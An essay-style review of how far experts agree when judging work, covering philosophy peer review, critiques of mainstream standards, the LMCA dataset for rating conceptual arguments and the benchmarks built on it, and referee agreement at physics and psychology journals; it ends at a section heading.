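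*Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* (Lee and Schunn 2011) describes an experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted articles to the prestigious psychology journals that had already published them, using invented author names and obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, and reviewers complained of serious methodological flaws. But the journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so inconsistent reviewing could explain much of the result without any prejudice about institutions.

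Critics disagree about how useful the survey still is. Vargas (2009) thought it was probably the best available guide to reputation among mainstream, research-active philosophers, but a poor guide to what they think of each other's quality. Bruya calls its methods severely flawed and its influence harmful. According to Leiter Reports (2015), the philosopher David Wallace answered that much of Bruya's own data analysis would not survive peer review in a quantitative science.

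One reply to the worry about shared training is that the same training has not made philosophers agree about God or free will. They must therefore have learned something more specific than a habit of thinking alike, plausibly standards of good work. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about training, but a weaker one to the worry about prestige. Philosophers could agree about reputations simply because they can all see who works at places like Princeton, whereas they can't look up whether we have free will. To rule this out, one would need their judgments of work whose author they don't know.

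### Referees at philosophy journals

Anonymous refereeing produces such judgments. Lee and Schunn wrote to the editors of 25 general philosophy journals and heard from 17. In their sample, 90% of journals hid authors' names from referees. They don't report how often two referees of the same paper agree.

Such a figure would be hard to get from these journals anyway. About 63% of the editors sometimes decided on the basis of a single report, so there was no second report to compare it with. Half considered choosing a referee who disagreed with the author, and 38% considered choosing referees who disagreed with one another, so the editor may have intended some of the disagreement between referees. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat?*, argues more generally that low agreement between referees is not enough by itself to discredit peer review.

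Jonathan Weisberg, as managing editor of the philosophy journal *Ergo*, observed that published papers have often been through several other journals first, and that readers never learn what the referees there thought. According to Daily Nous' *refereeing* pages, he also raised the possibility of journals publicly grading submissions. Grades from different journals would be useful data on agreement if the later referees had not seen the earlier grades.

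A simple agreement rate would not be enough. The journals that Lee and Schunn surveyed rejected about 92% of submissions on average, and two referees who each rejected papers at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time.

Lee and Schunn analysed the tone of 423 reviews of papers by philosophers and psychologists for the 2007 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. Reviews of philosophy papers contained about as much praise and criticism as reviews of psychology papers, but 13% of them included inflammatory criticism, against 7% for psychology. The conference rejected 41% of the philosophy papers and 20% of the psychology papers. Lee and Schunn suggest that a culture of negative evaluation in philosophy may be partly responsible. Nobody measured the papers' quality independently, so the philosophy papers may also have been weaker. Even harsh reviewers can agree about which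 papers are better.

Referees' own accounts suggest that they differ, at least in severity. In the comments on Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing*, Kenny Easwaran counted 67 reports he wrote in 2022 and 2023, of which 13 recommended rejection. Wallace said he rejected about 75% of papers, mostly because of technical errors. An anonymous referee had rejected nearly all of several dozen papers. Some of this variation may come from the papers themselves, since the referees read different ones and another commenter suggested that editors send the more promising submissions to senior people. The anonymous referee disagreed substantially with most of the few papers he or she recommended for publication, which is a small piece of evidence that philosophers can recognise competence in work they disagree with.

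Philosophers could disagree about manuscripts and still agree about people, partly because a referee can reject a paper without having a low opinion of its author. In 2024 *Ergo* abolished the verdict of "major revisions" (Daily Nous, *Ergo Eliminates "Major Revisions" Option for Editors and Referees*, 2024), so its referees must now reject even a very promising paper if it needs a lot of work. An opinion of a person also usually draws on several papers, talks and conversations. If a verdict on one paper had a reliability of 0.3, the average of verdicts on ten papers would have a reliability of about 0.81. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't if a judge dislikes someone's whole approach, and reading more of that person's papers won't correct for that.

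### When an objection becomes a rejection

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, thinks that referees give too much weight to whether they find a paper's argument successful. As Daily Nous reports, he would rather they asked how interesting and original the paper is and whether it is likely to change the debate, though he doesn't want journals to publish transparently bad arguments. He complains that referees who can think of an objection often treat it as a reason to reject, even when other experts would not find it convincing.

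If he is right, judgments of correctness affect judgments of quality even when no referee is unfair. Suppose a compatibilist referees a logically valid argument that free will and determinism are incompatible. Because she rejects the conclusion, she must reject at least one premise. If she recommends rejection whenever she has a serious objection to a premise, she will recommend rejecting every valid argument for incompatibilism, though she may sincerely report that she has never rejected a paper for disagreeing with her.

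In the same discussion, Sydney Penner explained why even referees who accept Chappell's point may fall into this habit. Finding an objection often requires little more than reading the paper, whereas judging originality requires wide knowledge of the literature. Penner had often found a paper illuminating and then discovered several others that made much the same point. A referee who wants to be confident in her judgment will therefore write about objections. Editors can magnify the effect, because about 40% of those in Lee and Schunn's survey said they never or rarely accept a paper that has received a negative review.

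Chappell suggests that referees ask whether most other experts would share their verdict on the argument, and whether a well-informed but undecided reader would become more or less confident in the conclusion after reading the paper. The second check is close to Chalmers's idea that a good argument can sway the undecided. Both checks require referees to predict how other people will react, and in the Metasurvey philosophers were often wrong about what their colleagues believe. Referees might still be better at predicting reactions to a particular argument than at guessing survey results, but nobody knows whether they are.

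It is also unclear how common the problem is. Some commenters doubted that referees reject papers merely for having contentious premises, and Chappell himself said it is very hard to know how influential these standards are.

In *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, Levy offers another explanation of why competent readers react so differently to the same paper. He thinks they vary in intellectual charity, which is roughly how hard they try to find something sensible in what they read. A small difference in charity can turn "revise and resubmit" into "reject". He mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who admired the French Marxists he read in his twenties and later dismissed much of the same work as bullshit.

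Levy concludes that what gets published is somewhat arbitrary but that journals still do a reasonable job of selecting excellent papers. Both can be true if there are many more good papers than places to publish them. He also argues that it can be rational to read a paper more charitably because of who wrote it or where it appeared. This complicates the objection from prestige, since a good reputation can be evidence that a difficult passage is worth the effort, though only to the extent that someone earlier judged the work on its merits.

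### Standards that outsiders do not share

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mainstream English-speaking philosophy. Most of the departments that Bourget and Chalmers used to compare 2009 with 2020 had a Gourmet Report score of at least 1.9, according to PhilPeople's *Target Population*. Philosophers outside the mainstream may not recognise the same work as good.

The sociologist Michèle Lamont found signs of this among other humanists and social scientists. Her book *How Professors Think* (2009) studies panels that award research fellowships across disciplines. Lee and Schunn quote her finding that programme officers urged panellists to keep an open mind about philosophy proposals, and came close to pleading for "affirmative action". Several panellists told her that philosophers live in a world apart, fail to explain why their work matters, or produce increasingly irrelevant and self-indulgent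 work. Some said that people from other fields have trouble judging philosophy, and that philosophers consider them unqualified to try.

These remarks mostly concern importance and the ability to judge. A historian might accept that a proposal on vagueness is rigorous and still see no point in funding it. Lamont's panels also mixed disciplines, so the remarks don't show whether philosophers agree with one another. They suggest, though, that any agreement among philosophers is hard for outsiders to check.

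Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, argue that quality control in philosophy favours one approach over others. Their main evidence comes from *Mind*, a leading British journal, under two editors, G. E. Moore and Gilbert Ryle. They say that in about 1924 or 1925 Moore changed the journal's policies to favour some approaches over others that were still thriving in Britain. One of the approaches it disfavoured was British idealism, which holds that reality is fundamentally mental. Katzav and Vaesen think that editors' preferences helped analytic philosophy later become the mainstream.

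They think that journals still have this bias. Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* prints long extracts from their paper, in which they call the current standards "m-rigour" and "m-clarity", with "m" for mainstream. M-rigour mostly belongs to adversarial argument that aims at correct answers. M-clarity means roughly that other mainstream philosophers can follow the work easily, partly because it uses their standard forms of expression. Their case against enforcing these standards goes as follows:

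1. Peer review has authority only if the community that a journal serves shares the journal's standards.
2. Leading journals influence who gets jobs and grants, so they serve everyone who seeks work in philosophy, including continental philosophers, many who work on African philosophy, and feminist critics of the mainstream.
3. Many of these people do not share the mainstream standards.
4. Philosophers persistently disagree about the answers, and those who have studied the matter have no agreed grounds for thinking that any approach reliably finds them.
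5. Journals should therefore treat all available and proposed standards as epistemically equal, and judge work by its novelty and significance.

Katzav and Vaesen do not deny that mainstream philosophers widely agree about how to do philosophy, but they reject the idea that this agreement gives mainstream standards any special authority. They would like journals to match referees to a paper's approach, publish referees' reports, and perhaps reject about 60% of submissions instead of more than 90%.

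Some readers replied that Moore may simply have rejected bad work. We can't tell from the history alone, because an editor who excludes an approach out of prejudice leaves much the same record as one who excludes it for poor reasoning. Another commenter recalled Moore's attack on Edvard Westermarck, who held that moral judgments express emotions. Many philosophers now defend similar views, and the commenter thought Moore had accused Westermarck of blunders he didn't make. If so, a very able philosopher mistook competent work he disagreed with for incompetent work, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

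The best reply to Katzav and Vaesen is that standards can be useful even if they don't reliably lead to the truth. Someone who offers an argument claims that its premises support its conclusion. A referee who finds that they don't has found a failure by the author's own standard, whether the author is an idealist or a naturalist. Ignoring an obvious objection is the same kind of failure, although philosophers disagree about which objections are obvious. One reader also pointed out that treating every proposed standard as equal would mean accepting one under which journals should publish any paper that mentions the actor John Stamos.

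This reply defends only part of the mainstream standard. It does not justify rejecting a careful argument for its unfamiliar idiom, and it does not apply to philosophical writing that is not meant as argument. It also leaves editors with no neutral way to decide which topics deserve space. Katzav and Vaesen's own proposal has a similar difficulty, because philosophers from different traditions may disagree about significance at least as much as about rigor.

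## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophy journals yield few independent verdicts on the same paper, and philosophers can't judge a famous department without knowing who works there. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, the AI safety researchers Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected independent verdicts on something much smaller, a single objection to a short argument. They want to make AI models better at conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory or whether humans have free will. Nobody has access to the right answers, and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can still make progress by debating arguments.

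We can't mark a model's answers right or wrong when nobody knows the correct ones, so Cooper and colleagues propose marking how well it judges arguments instead. They think people can evaluate philosophical arguments with less controversy than philosophical conclusions, especially if each argument responds to a stated position, and that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good. Bob could object that our moral intuitions in trolley cases seem to depend on more than consequences, or that utilitarianism gets into trouble if the amount of good in the world is infinite. Both objections are sensible. The trolley objection is more central, but the infinity objection is harder to argue with. If Alice had said she was only talking about finite cases, the infinity objection would be nearly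 irrelevant. So if we know what Alice claimed, we can say a lot about Bob's objections without deciding whether she is right.

Cooper and colleagues say arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. They point out that few big philosophical debates have ever ended, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. But philosophers can agree on which arguments a student needs to know without agreeing on how good those arguments are. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, most respondents believed in a knowable external world but split six ways on the best response to skepticism about it. Admittedly, picking the best of six responses is harder than judging whether one objection damages one position.

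The claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions has less support. Cooper and colleagues observe that people do use arguments to reach conclusions. However, Chalmers thinks philosophers have found better arguments over time without converging on answers to the big questions. Even if Alice had perfectly accurate ratings of both of Bob's objections, she would still have to decide how much they count against everything that favours utilitarianism.

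### How the rubric works

The dataset, later named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. The first version had 951 critiques, and language models wrote about half of them. Raters do not see where a critique came from, although they can often tell when a model wrote it. Rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

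They score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements are true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can one pin down what the critique means? |
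| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the critique? |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Centrality and strength both measure how much a reader should change her mind. Suppose an author thinks X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that refuted X would reduce this by a third, to 50%, so its centrality is about 1/3. If the critique only halved the probability of X, its strength would be 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the extent to which the critique refutes the whole position, here about 1/6. Raters start from this product when choosing the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

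Several rules are meant to keep the rater's own opinions out of the scores. She has to imagine someone who finds the position convincing and hasn't yet thought of any objections, which is similar to Chappell's advice that referees consider a well-informed but undecided reader. An appeal to authority, such as objecting to dualism because most philosophers reject it, gets a strength of 0. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers the correctness score but usually not the strength score. A critique gets a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of the position.

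A rater's opinions can still affect her scores under these rules, because when she can't check a statement, she scores its correctness by how likely she thinks it is to be true.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Many philosophers hold that no set of purely descriptive statements can entail a moral conclusion. The position offers this as a counterexample, with names from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

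1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and its author says both premises are descriptive, since one is a report of a belief and the other is a claim that certain beliefs are true.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This fails because premise 1 is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Another critique is that premise 2 contains the "ought". For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply the moral claim that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do.

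Oesterheld, Cooper and their colleague Chi Nguyen, in that order, gave the two critiques these scores:

| | "Premise 1 contains an ought" | "Premise 2 is a moral claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques conclude that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought". All three raters put them at opposite ends of the scale, whereas a rater who rewarded conclusions she agreed with would have scored them alike. The case is easy, though, because the mistake about premise 1 is close to a mistake in logic. Even here, a determined defender could insist that premise 2 only describes how reliable Aunt Dahlia is.

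The AI model Claude Opus 4 made the mistake the raters avoided. It gave the failed critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, on the grounds that the content of Aunt Dahlia's belief is a moral statement.

To compare two sets of scores, Cooper and colleagues calculate a distance between them, where Δ is the size of the difference on each dimension:

$$d = 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{strength}\times\text{centrality}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

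When the human rater finds a critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity scores count, each with a weight of one half. On the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument, Nguyen's distance from Cooper was 0.045, and Claude Opus 4's was 0.73 (0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10).

### The rating test

To find out how closely the raters agreed, the researchers took a random subset of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated 23. Nobody saw anyone else's scores at this stage. The raters then discussed their differences and revised their scores, partly in writing and partly in two meetings totaling seven or eight hours. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique, not merely because others disagreed.

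This table shows the distances from the average of everyone's final scores. Where it gives a range, the figures are for the closest and the furthest rater:

| | Whole test set | The 23 critiques that all six rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 comparison | 0.169 | 0.153 |

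The raters' figures look slightly better than they should, because the average includes each rater's own scores but not GPT-5's. With four raters, someone who is 0.06 from the average of all four is 0.08 from the average of the other three. Still, the gap between the raters and GPT-5 is mostly too large for this to explain.

Many of the large initial disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently or had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were true. Others were about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation, or whether a line of argument was basically right. After discussion, the raters' scores were within 0.3 of each other on nearly all of these critiques.

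The study's most direct support for rating arguments instead of conclusions is a case in which the raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. Graham's praise of van Inwagen's book as the best modern treatment of free will is a similar example, but the raters gave numerical scores and recorded their first ones before they knew what the others thought. The raters' close agreement is only one case, however, and it came after discussion. A better test would record every rater's view of every conclusion in advance and check whether people who accept a conclusion give higher scores to the critiques that favour it.

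Cooper and colleagues also did not ask the raters to score how plausible the positions themselves were. The study therefore shows that the raters agreed fairly well about the arguments, but not how much better than they would have agreed about the positions.

### Three disagreements that remained

Three large disagreements remained after discussion. In one, the raters had interpreted a text differently and still found each other's interpretations implausible.

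Another critique addressed the position that lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people can do that. It compared two people without legs, one born that way and the other mutilated by the government soon after birth. Both live with the same limitation, so it seems odd to say that only one of them is unfree to walk around. Oesterheld, Kastner and Nguyen found this fairly persuasive and gave it between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, while Cooper gave it 0.35. All four agreed that it attacked something central to the position.

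The critique is an intuition pump, an example meant to get the reader to share a reaction. Someone who believes that freedom is the absence of interference by other people may not have that reaction, and would then rate the argument lower because of her view of the conclusion. Under the rubric, raters combine their own reaction with a guess at what the average person would find intuitive. That may help, but the Metasurvey is a reason to doubt such guesses.

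In the remaining case, the position was that the government should relocate households until every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposed such a policy would obviously have thought of this objection already. If so, the author would learn nothing new from the critique.

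Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused far more trouble than intuitions or prior opinions, both in the test and in the rest of the dataset. The raters even debated which claim was the main conclusion of a blog post that Oesterheld himself had written. In another example, an author argues that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic replies that deafening a baby harms that baby, whereas choosing an embryo determines which child will exist. Many people find this reply intuitive, but philosophers have well-known arguments against the moral theory behind it. It is unclear whether a rater should consider those arguments if neither text mentions them.

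Cooper and colleagues think such problems support their claim about context, because a position that spelled out its background assumptions would leave less to argue about. This is plausible for both the deaf embryo and the relocation policy. But they did not have people rate the same critiques with and without the extra background, so they haven't shown how much it helps. Stating the background also takes space and can start new arguments about whether it is right.

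Only one of the three disagreements came down to an intuition, which is encouraging, but this may reflect the choice of texts more than the nature of philosophy. Raters still have to deal with the contestable premises that Chalmers blames for the lack of convergence. If a position rests entirely on the claim that God exists, and a critic denies it, a rater can't score the critique's strength without taking a view about God. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their method should work well when a critic has misread the position or made a mistake in reasoning, and less well when two careful people have traced their disagreement to a premise.

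### Colleagues who share a standard

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) lists Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, as the affiliation of all four people who rated the whole test set. People who work together on similar questions may share assumptions that other experts would reject. A utilitarian, a Thomist and a follower of Wittgenstein would probably differ more about which intuitions are compelling, and perhaps about what a good critique looks like. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

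*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets in which people judge the quality of arguments. It found little diversity among the judges and often little information about who they were. Cooper and colleagues at least name their raters and keep every original score, so readers can see who disagreed with whom.

The discussion might also have led raters to conform. After eight hours with colleagues, a rater can be tempted to give way on a score of 0.4, whatever the instructions. Scores in the middle of the scale may be the easiest to change, because raters occasionally found no concrete reason for differences of less than 0.3 there.

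But conformity can't account for all the agreement. The raters' independent first scores were already closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. Across the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, his distance from her first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Before the discussion, Cooper also went back over most of her ratings in the test set, without seeing the other people's ratings but with some models' ratings available. Her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the distance at which she and the others ended up. She thought that rereading had helped her much more than the models had. Part of the agreement therefore seems to come from careful reading rather than from giving way to others, though she may also have persuaded her colleagues in the meetings and pulled the average towards her own scores.

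The agreement also depends on which critiques the raters saw. In the first version of the dataset, the average overall score was only a little over 0.3, and many of the critiques by language models were weak. Raters can agree more easily that a critique is hopeless than on how to rank two good ones, as Erosheva and colleagues found with grant applications. The 2025 figures don't show how well the raters would agree on the better half of the critiques.

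### Scoring AI models against the raters

Cooper and colleagues report that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. The totals imply that at least 782 critiques have only one rating, so one person's judgment is the standard for much of the dataset.

Researchers use LMCA to test how well AI models judge arguments. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, so a perfect correlation would score 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the human ratings are noisy.

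That estimate implies a reliability of roughly 0.72 for the ratings if the noise is random, because reliability is then the square of the ideal judge's correlation of 0.85. The corresponding figures for a single reviewer of American grant proposals were 0.37 and 0.34. The comparison favors the LMCA raters because they share an employer and a detailed rubric, and because the critiques they rate range from worthless to decisive. A correlation also ignores differences in how harshly raters score, unlike the ICC for journal reviewers, but 0.72 is still high for judgments about philosophy.

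LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026, and two other tests make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever assigns a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. DTBench has 407 questions about decision problems in which an agent faces accurate predictions of its own behaviour or deals with copies of itself. Some conclusions about such problems are contested, so DTBench, as Epoch AI describes, separates 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, from the 407, which have objectively correct answers. Only the 407 count towards the index.

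The highest expected score on the index is about 91, because the ceiling is 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

A model can also learn the raters' standard from fairly few examples. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model far less capable than Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge in that comparison. Before training, Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that the human expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. It made the same mistake with only 10% of the equally poor human-written critiques, perhaps because it mistook fluent and confident prose for good reasoning. The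 researchers then trained it on a few hundred of the expert's ratings and tested it on critiques it hadn't seen. It no longer scored any of the poor ones at 0.9 or higher, and it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement was in recognising bad critiques. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model had not just memorised phrases.

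This is some evidence that the ratings follow a consistent pattern, since nobody could predict arbitrary scores for new critiques. But a model can learn a consistent prejudice as easily as a consistent insight, and a model that gave credit for a good point Cooper had missed would lose marks for it. To reduce this risk, Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best models, although this may also have led her to adopt mistakes that the models share. Agreement with Cooper also can't show whether experts who agree are likely to be right.

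### Strength, centrality and the size of a claim

Although the raters mostly agreed on how good a critique was, they had trouble agreeing on why. One position in the dataset recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critique replies that it does require strategy. Suppose Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance, she should vote only for A, even though she approves of B as well. Four raters scored this critique as follows:

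| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden gave the same overall score, and their ratings for centrality and strength multiplied to almost the same number, but Cooper rated the critique as more central than Finnveden did, and Finnveden rated it as stronger.

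Cooper and colleagues explain how this can happen without either rater making a mistake. Suppose a critique says approval voting is bad because it violates an extremely important criterion, but the criterion isn't actually important. If the critique is aimed at the claim that approval voting meets all the important criteria, it fails to refute a central claim, so it might get 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. If it is aimed only at the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, it refutes a claim that hardly matters, so it might get 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. The product is 0.1 either way. Critics rarely say exactly which claim they are attacking, and this ambiguity is so common that the raters stopped trying to resolve disagreements about the two scores separately. They kept both in the rubric because the split helped them think and understand each other's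 ratings.

Referees can similarly agree about what a paper shows but score its rigor and importance differently because they disagree about what it claims. Suppose a paper shows convincingly that a method for detecting lies works on one small AI model, and hints that it will work on larger ones. A referee who takes the hint as the main claim will find the evidence inadequate and give the paper a low score for rigor. Another, who takes the paper to be about the small model only, will find the evidence excellent but give the paper a low score for importance. The two may well make the same recommendation, but a study of their review forms would record disagreement on both qualities.

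The analogy is imperfect because centrality is how much a claim matters to one position, whereas importance is how much a result matters to a field or a practical goal. Two referees can disagree about importance even if they read the paper in exactly the same way. Strength is also broader than rigor, since it depends on whether the critique's premises are convincing as well as on whether they support its conclusion. But the example suggests that authors and editors could remove some disagreement with little effort by stating a paper's main claim in one sentence and asking every referee to judge that claim.

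## Whether experts agree more about rigor than about importance

If experts agree more about rigor than about importance, two referees of the same paper should differ less in their scores for rigor than in their scores for importance. Thelwall and Hołyst checked this at *SciPost Physics*, an online journal that publishes its referees' reports. Its referees can score a paper's validity, significance and originality on a six-point scale from "poor" to "top". Validity is the closest of these to rigor.

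They chose theoretical papers because one person can usually follow the whole paper. A theoretical physicist can in principle check every formula and assumption, while few reviewers know all the specialised techniques that a cell biology paper may combine. Physics is also a mature field with relatively few disputes about method, so if reviewers agree about rigor in any field, they should agree about it in theoretical physics.

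Thelwall and Hołyst found 505 theoretical papers with scores from at least two reviewers, and compared the first two:

| | Validity | Significance | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC for one reviewer | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Average gap between the two scores | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Reviewers who gave the top score | 28% | 9% | 10% |

Reviewers agreed most on validity, but the differences were small and the confidence intervals overlap. Although 86% of pairs of scores matched or differed by one point, much of this closeness could be due to chance, because reviewers rarely gave the lowest three scores. On a rough calculation, reviewers who drew their scores at random from a similar distribution would be within a point of each other 70% to 75% of the time.

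Validity scores were spread at least as widely as the others, so range restriction probably isn't the reason that agreement on validity wasn't much higher than on the other criteria. Such restriction could have occurred if authors and editors had kept careless papers away from the referees. The referees at *SciPost Physics* don't seem unusually erratic either. When Thelwall and Hołyst added the three scores together, the ICC was 0.45, compared with 0.40 for physicists who scored published papers in Italy's national research assessment.

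The reviewers treated validity as a separate quality. The correlation between a reviewer's scores for significance and originality was 0.63, but the correlation between validity and originality was only 0.38. A reviewer's score for significance predicted her own score for originality better than it predicted another reviewer's score for significance.

### Why physicists disagreed about validity

Thelwall and Hołyst also read the reports on 57 papers whose validity scores differed by at least two points. They could find the harsher reviewer's reasons for 49 of the papers. The most common were inadequate explanations (22 reports) and invalid assumptions (19). Eight reviewers wanted more evidence and six wanted a better comparison with earlier work. Only three said the results were wrong.

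Many of these disagreements were therefore about premises rather than rigor in the strict sense, which doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. A physicist who says that an approximation is too crude is rejecting a premise, as a compatibilist does when she rejects an argument against free will. Reviewers might agree more if the form asked separately whether the assumptions are acceptable and whether the results follow from them. But they might not, because some reviewers complained that the authors hadn't explained or justified their assumptions, which is a complaint about rigor.

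Reviewers can also count the same problem against different criteria. One reviewer of a paper doubted that a proposed experiment was feasible and gave the paper 3 out of 6 for validity. The other also wanted more analysis of how the scheme would work in realistic conditions, but gave it a 5. Thelwall and Hołyst suggest that the more generous reviewer may have seen this as a problem with the paper's significance. Conversely, three of the reviewers gave a low score for significance because they thought the results were invalid. The people who rated critiques for LMCA had similar trouble separating strength from centrality.

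Some of the disagreement may come from differences in effort, since a few reviewers admitted they hadn't checked the working. But Thelwall and Hołyst think the largest cause is that the journal never defines its scale. One reviewer may compare a paper with Nobel Prize work and another with an average article in the journal. Such differences would add noise to all three scores, and might make the levels of agreement on validity and significance look more similar than they are.

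### Older studies of journal reviewers

Reviewers at other journals have agreed even less. Thelwall and Hołyst collected ICCs for separate criteria from earlier studies, mostly in psychology. The table below groups the criteria that come closest to rigor and importance:

| | Design or methods | Interpretation or conclusions | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Work Research* | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
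| *Canadian Journal of Behavioural Science* | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* | 0.33 | | 0.23 |
| *South African Journal of Psychology* | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| An interdisciplinary conference | 0.21 | | 0.17 |
| *Journal of Counseling Psychology* | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* | 0.27 | | 0.33 |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 0.19 | | 0.28 |
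| *Developmental Review* | | 0.21 | 0.23 |

(The conference asked about "soundness" in the review-form sense, and *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* combined significance with originality.)

Reviewers agreed more about design or methods than about importance at five of the eight venues with both figures, and less at two. Average agreement was 0.29 for design or methods and 0.24 for importance. But the question closest to rigor is whether the authors interpreted their results properly and drew conclusions that the data support. Reviewers agreed more about this than about importance at only one of five journals, and less at three. They seem to agree more easily on whether a study's design is suitable than on what its results show.

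I wouldn't lean hard on any single number here.

The figures for *Social Work Research* are based on 34 to 54 papers, and choosing different questions would change the comparison. For example, reviewers for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* hardly agreed on whether a paper's problem was interesting (0.07).

Judges can agree closely about rigor when they answer narrow questions about many papers. In one study that Thelwall and Hołyst describe, nine judges assessed the same 36 review articles in the health sciences. Their agreement, measured by the ICC, was 0.87 on whether the authors had reported how they searched for studies, 0.68 on whether they had avoided bias in selecting them, and 0.40 on whether the data supported the conclusions. These judges could compare each article with 35 others, whereas a journal referee usually sees one paper at a time. Narrow questions are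 not enough to ensure agreement, because reviewers for *Social Work Research* had an ICC of about zero on whether the statistics were correct.

Editors may cause some of the disagreement by choosing reviewers with different expertise. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, argues that specialists notice different features of the same work, so their disagreement need not be noise or bias. Suppose an editor sends a paper to a statistician and to an expert on its subject. If only the statistician finds a fatal error, their scores for rigor will be far apart, but the editor has learned what she needed to know. She shouldn't average the two scores, since the error is fatal even if the other reviewer missed it.

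### Forms that ask about each separately

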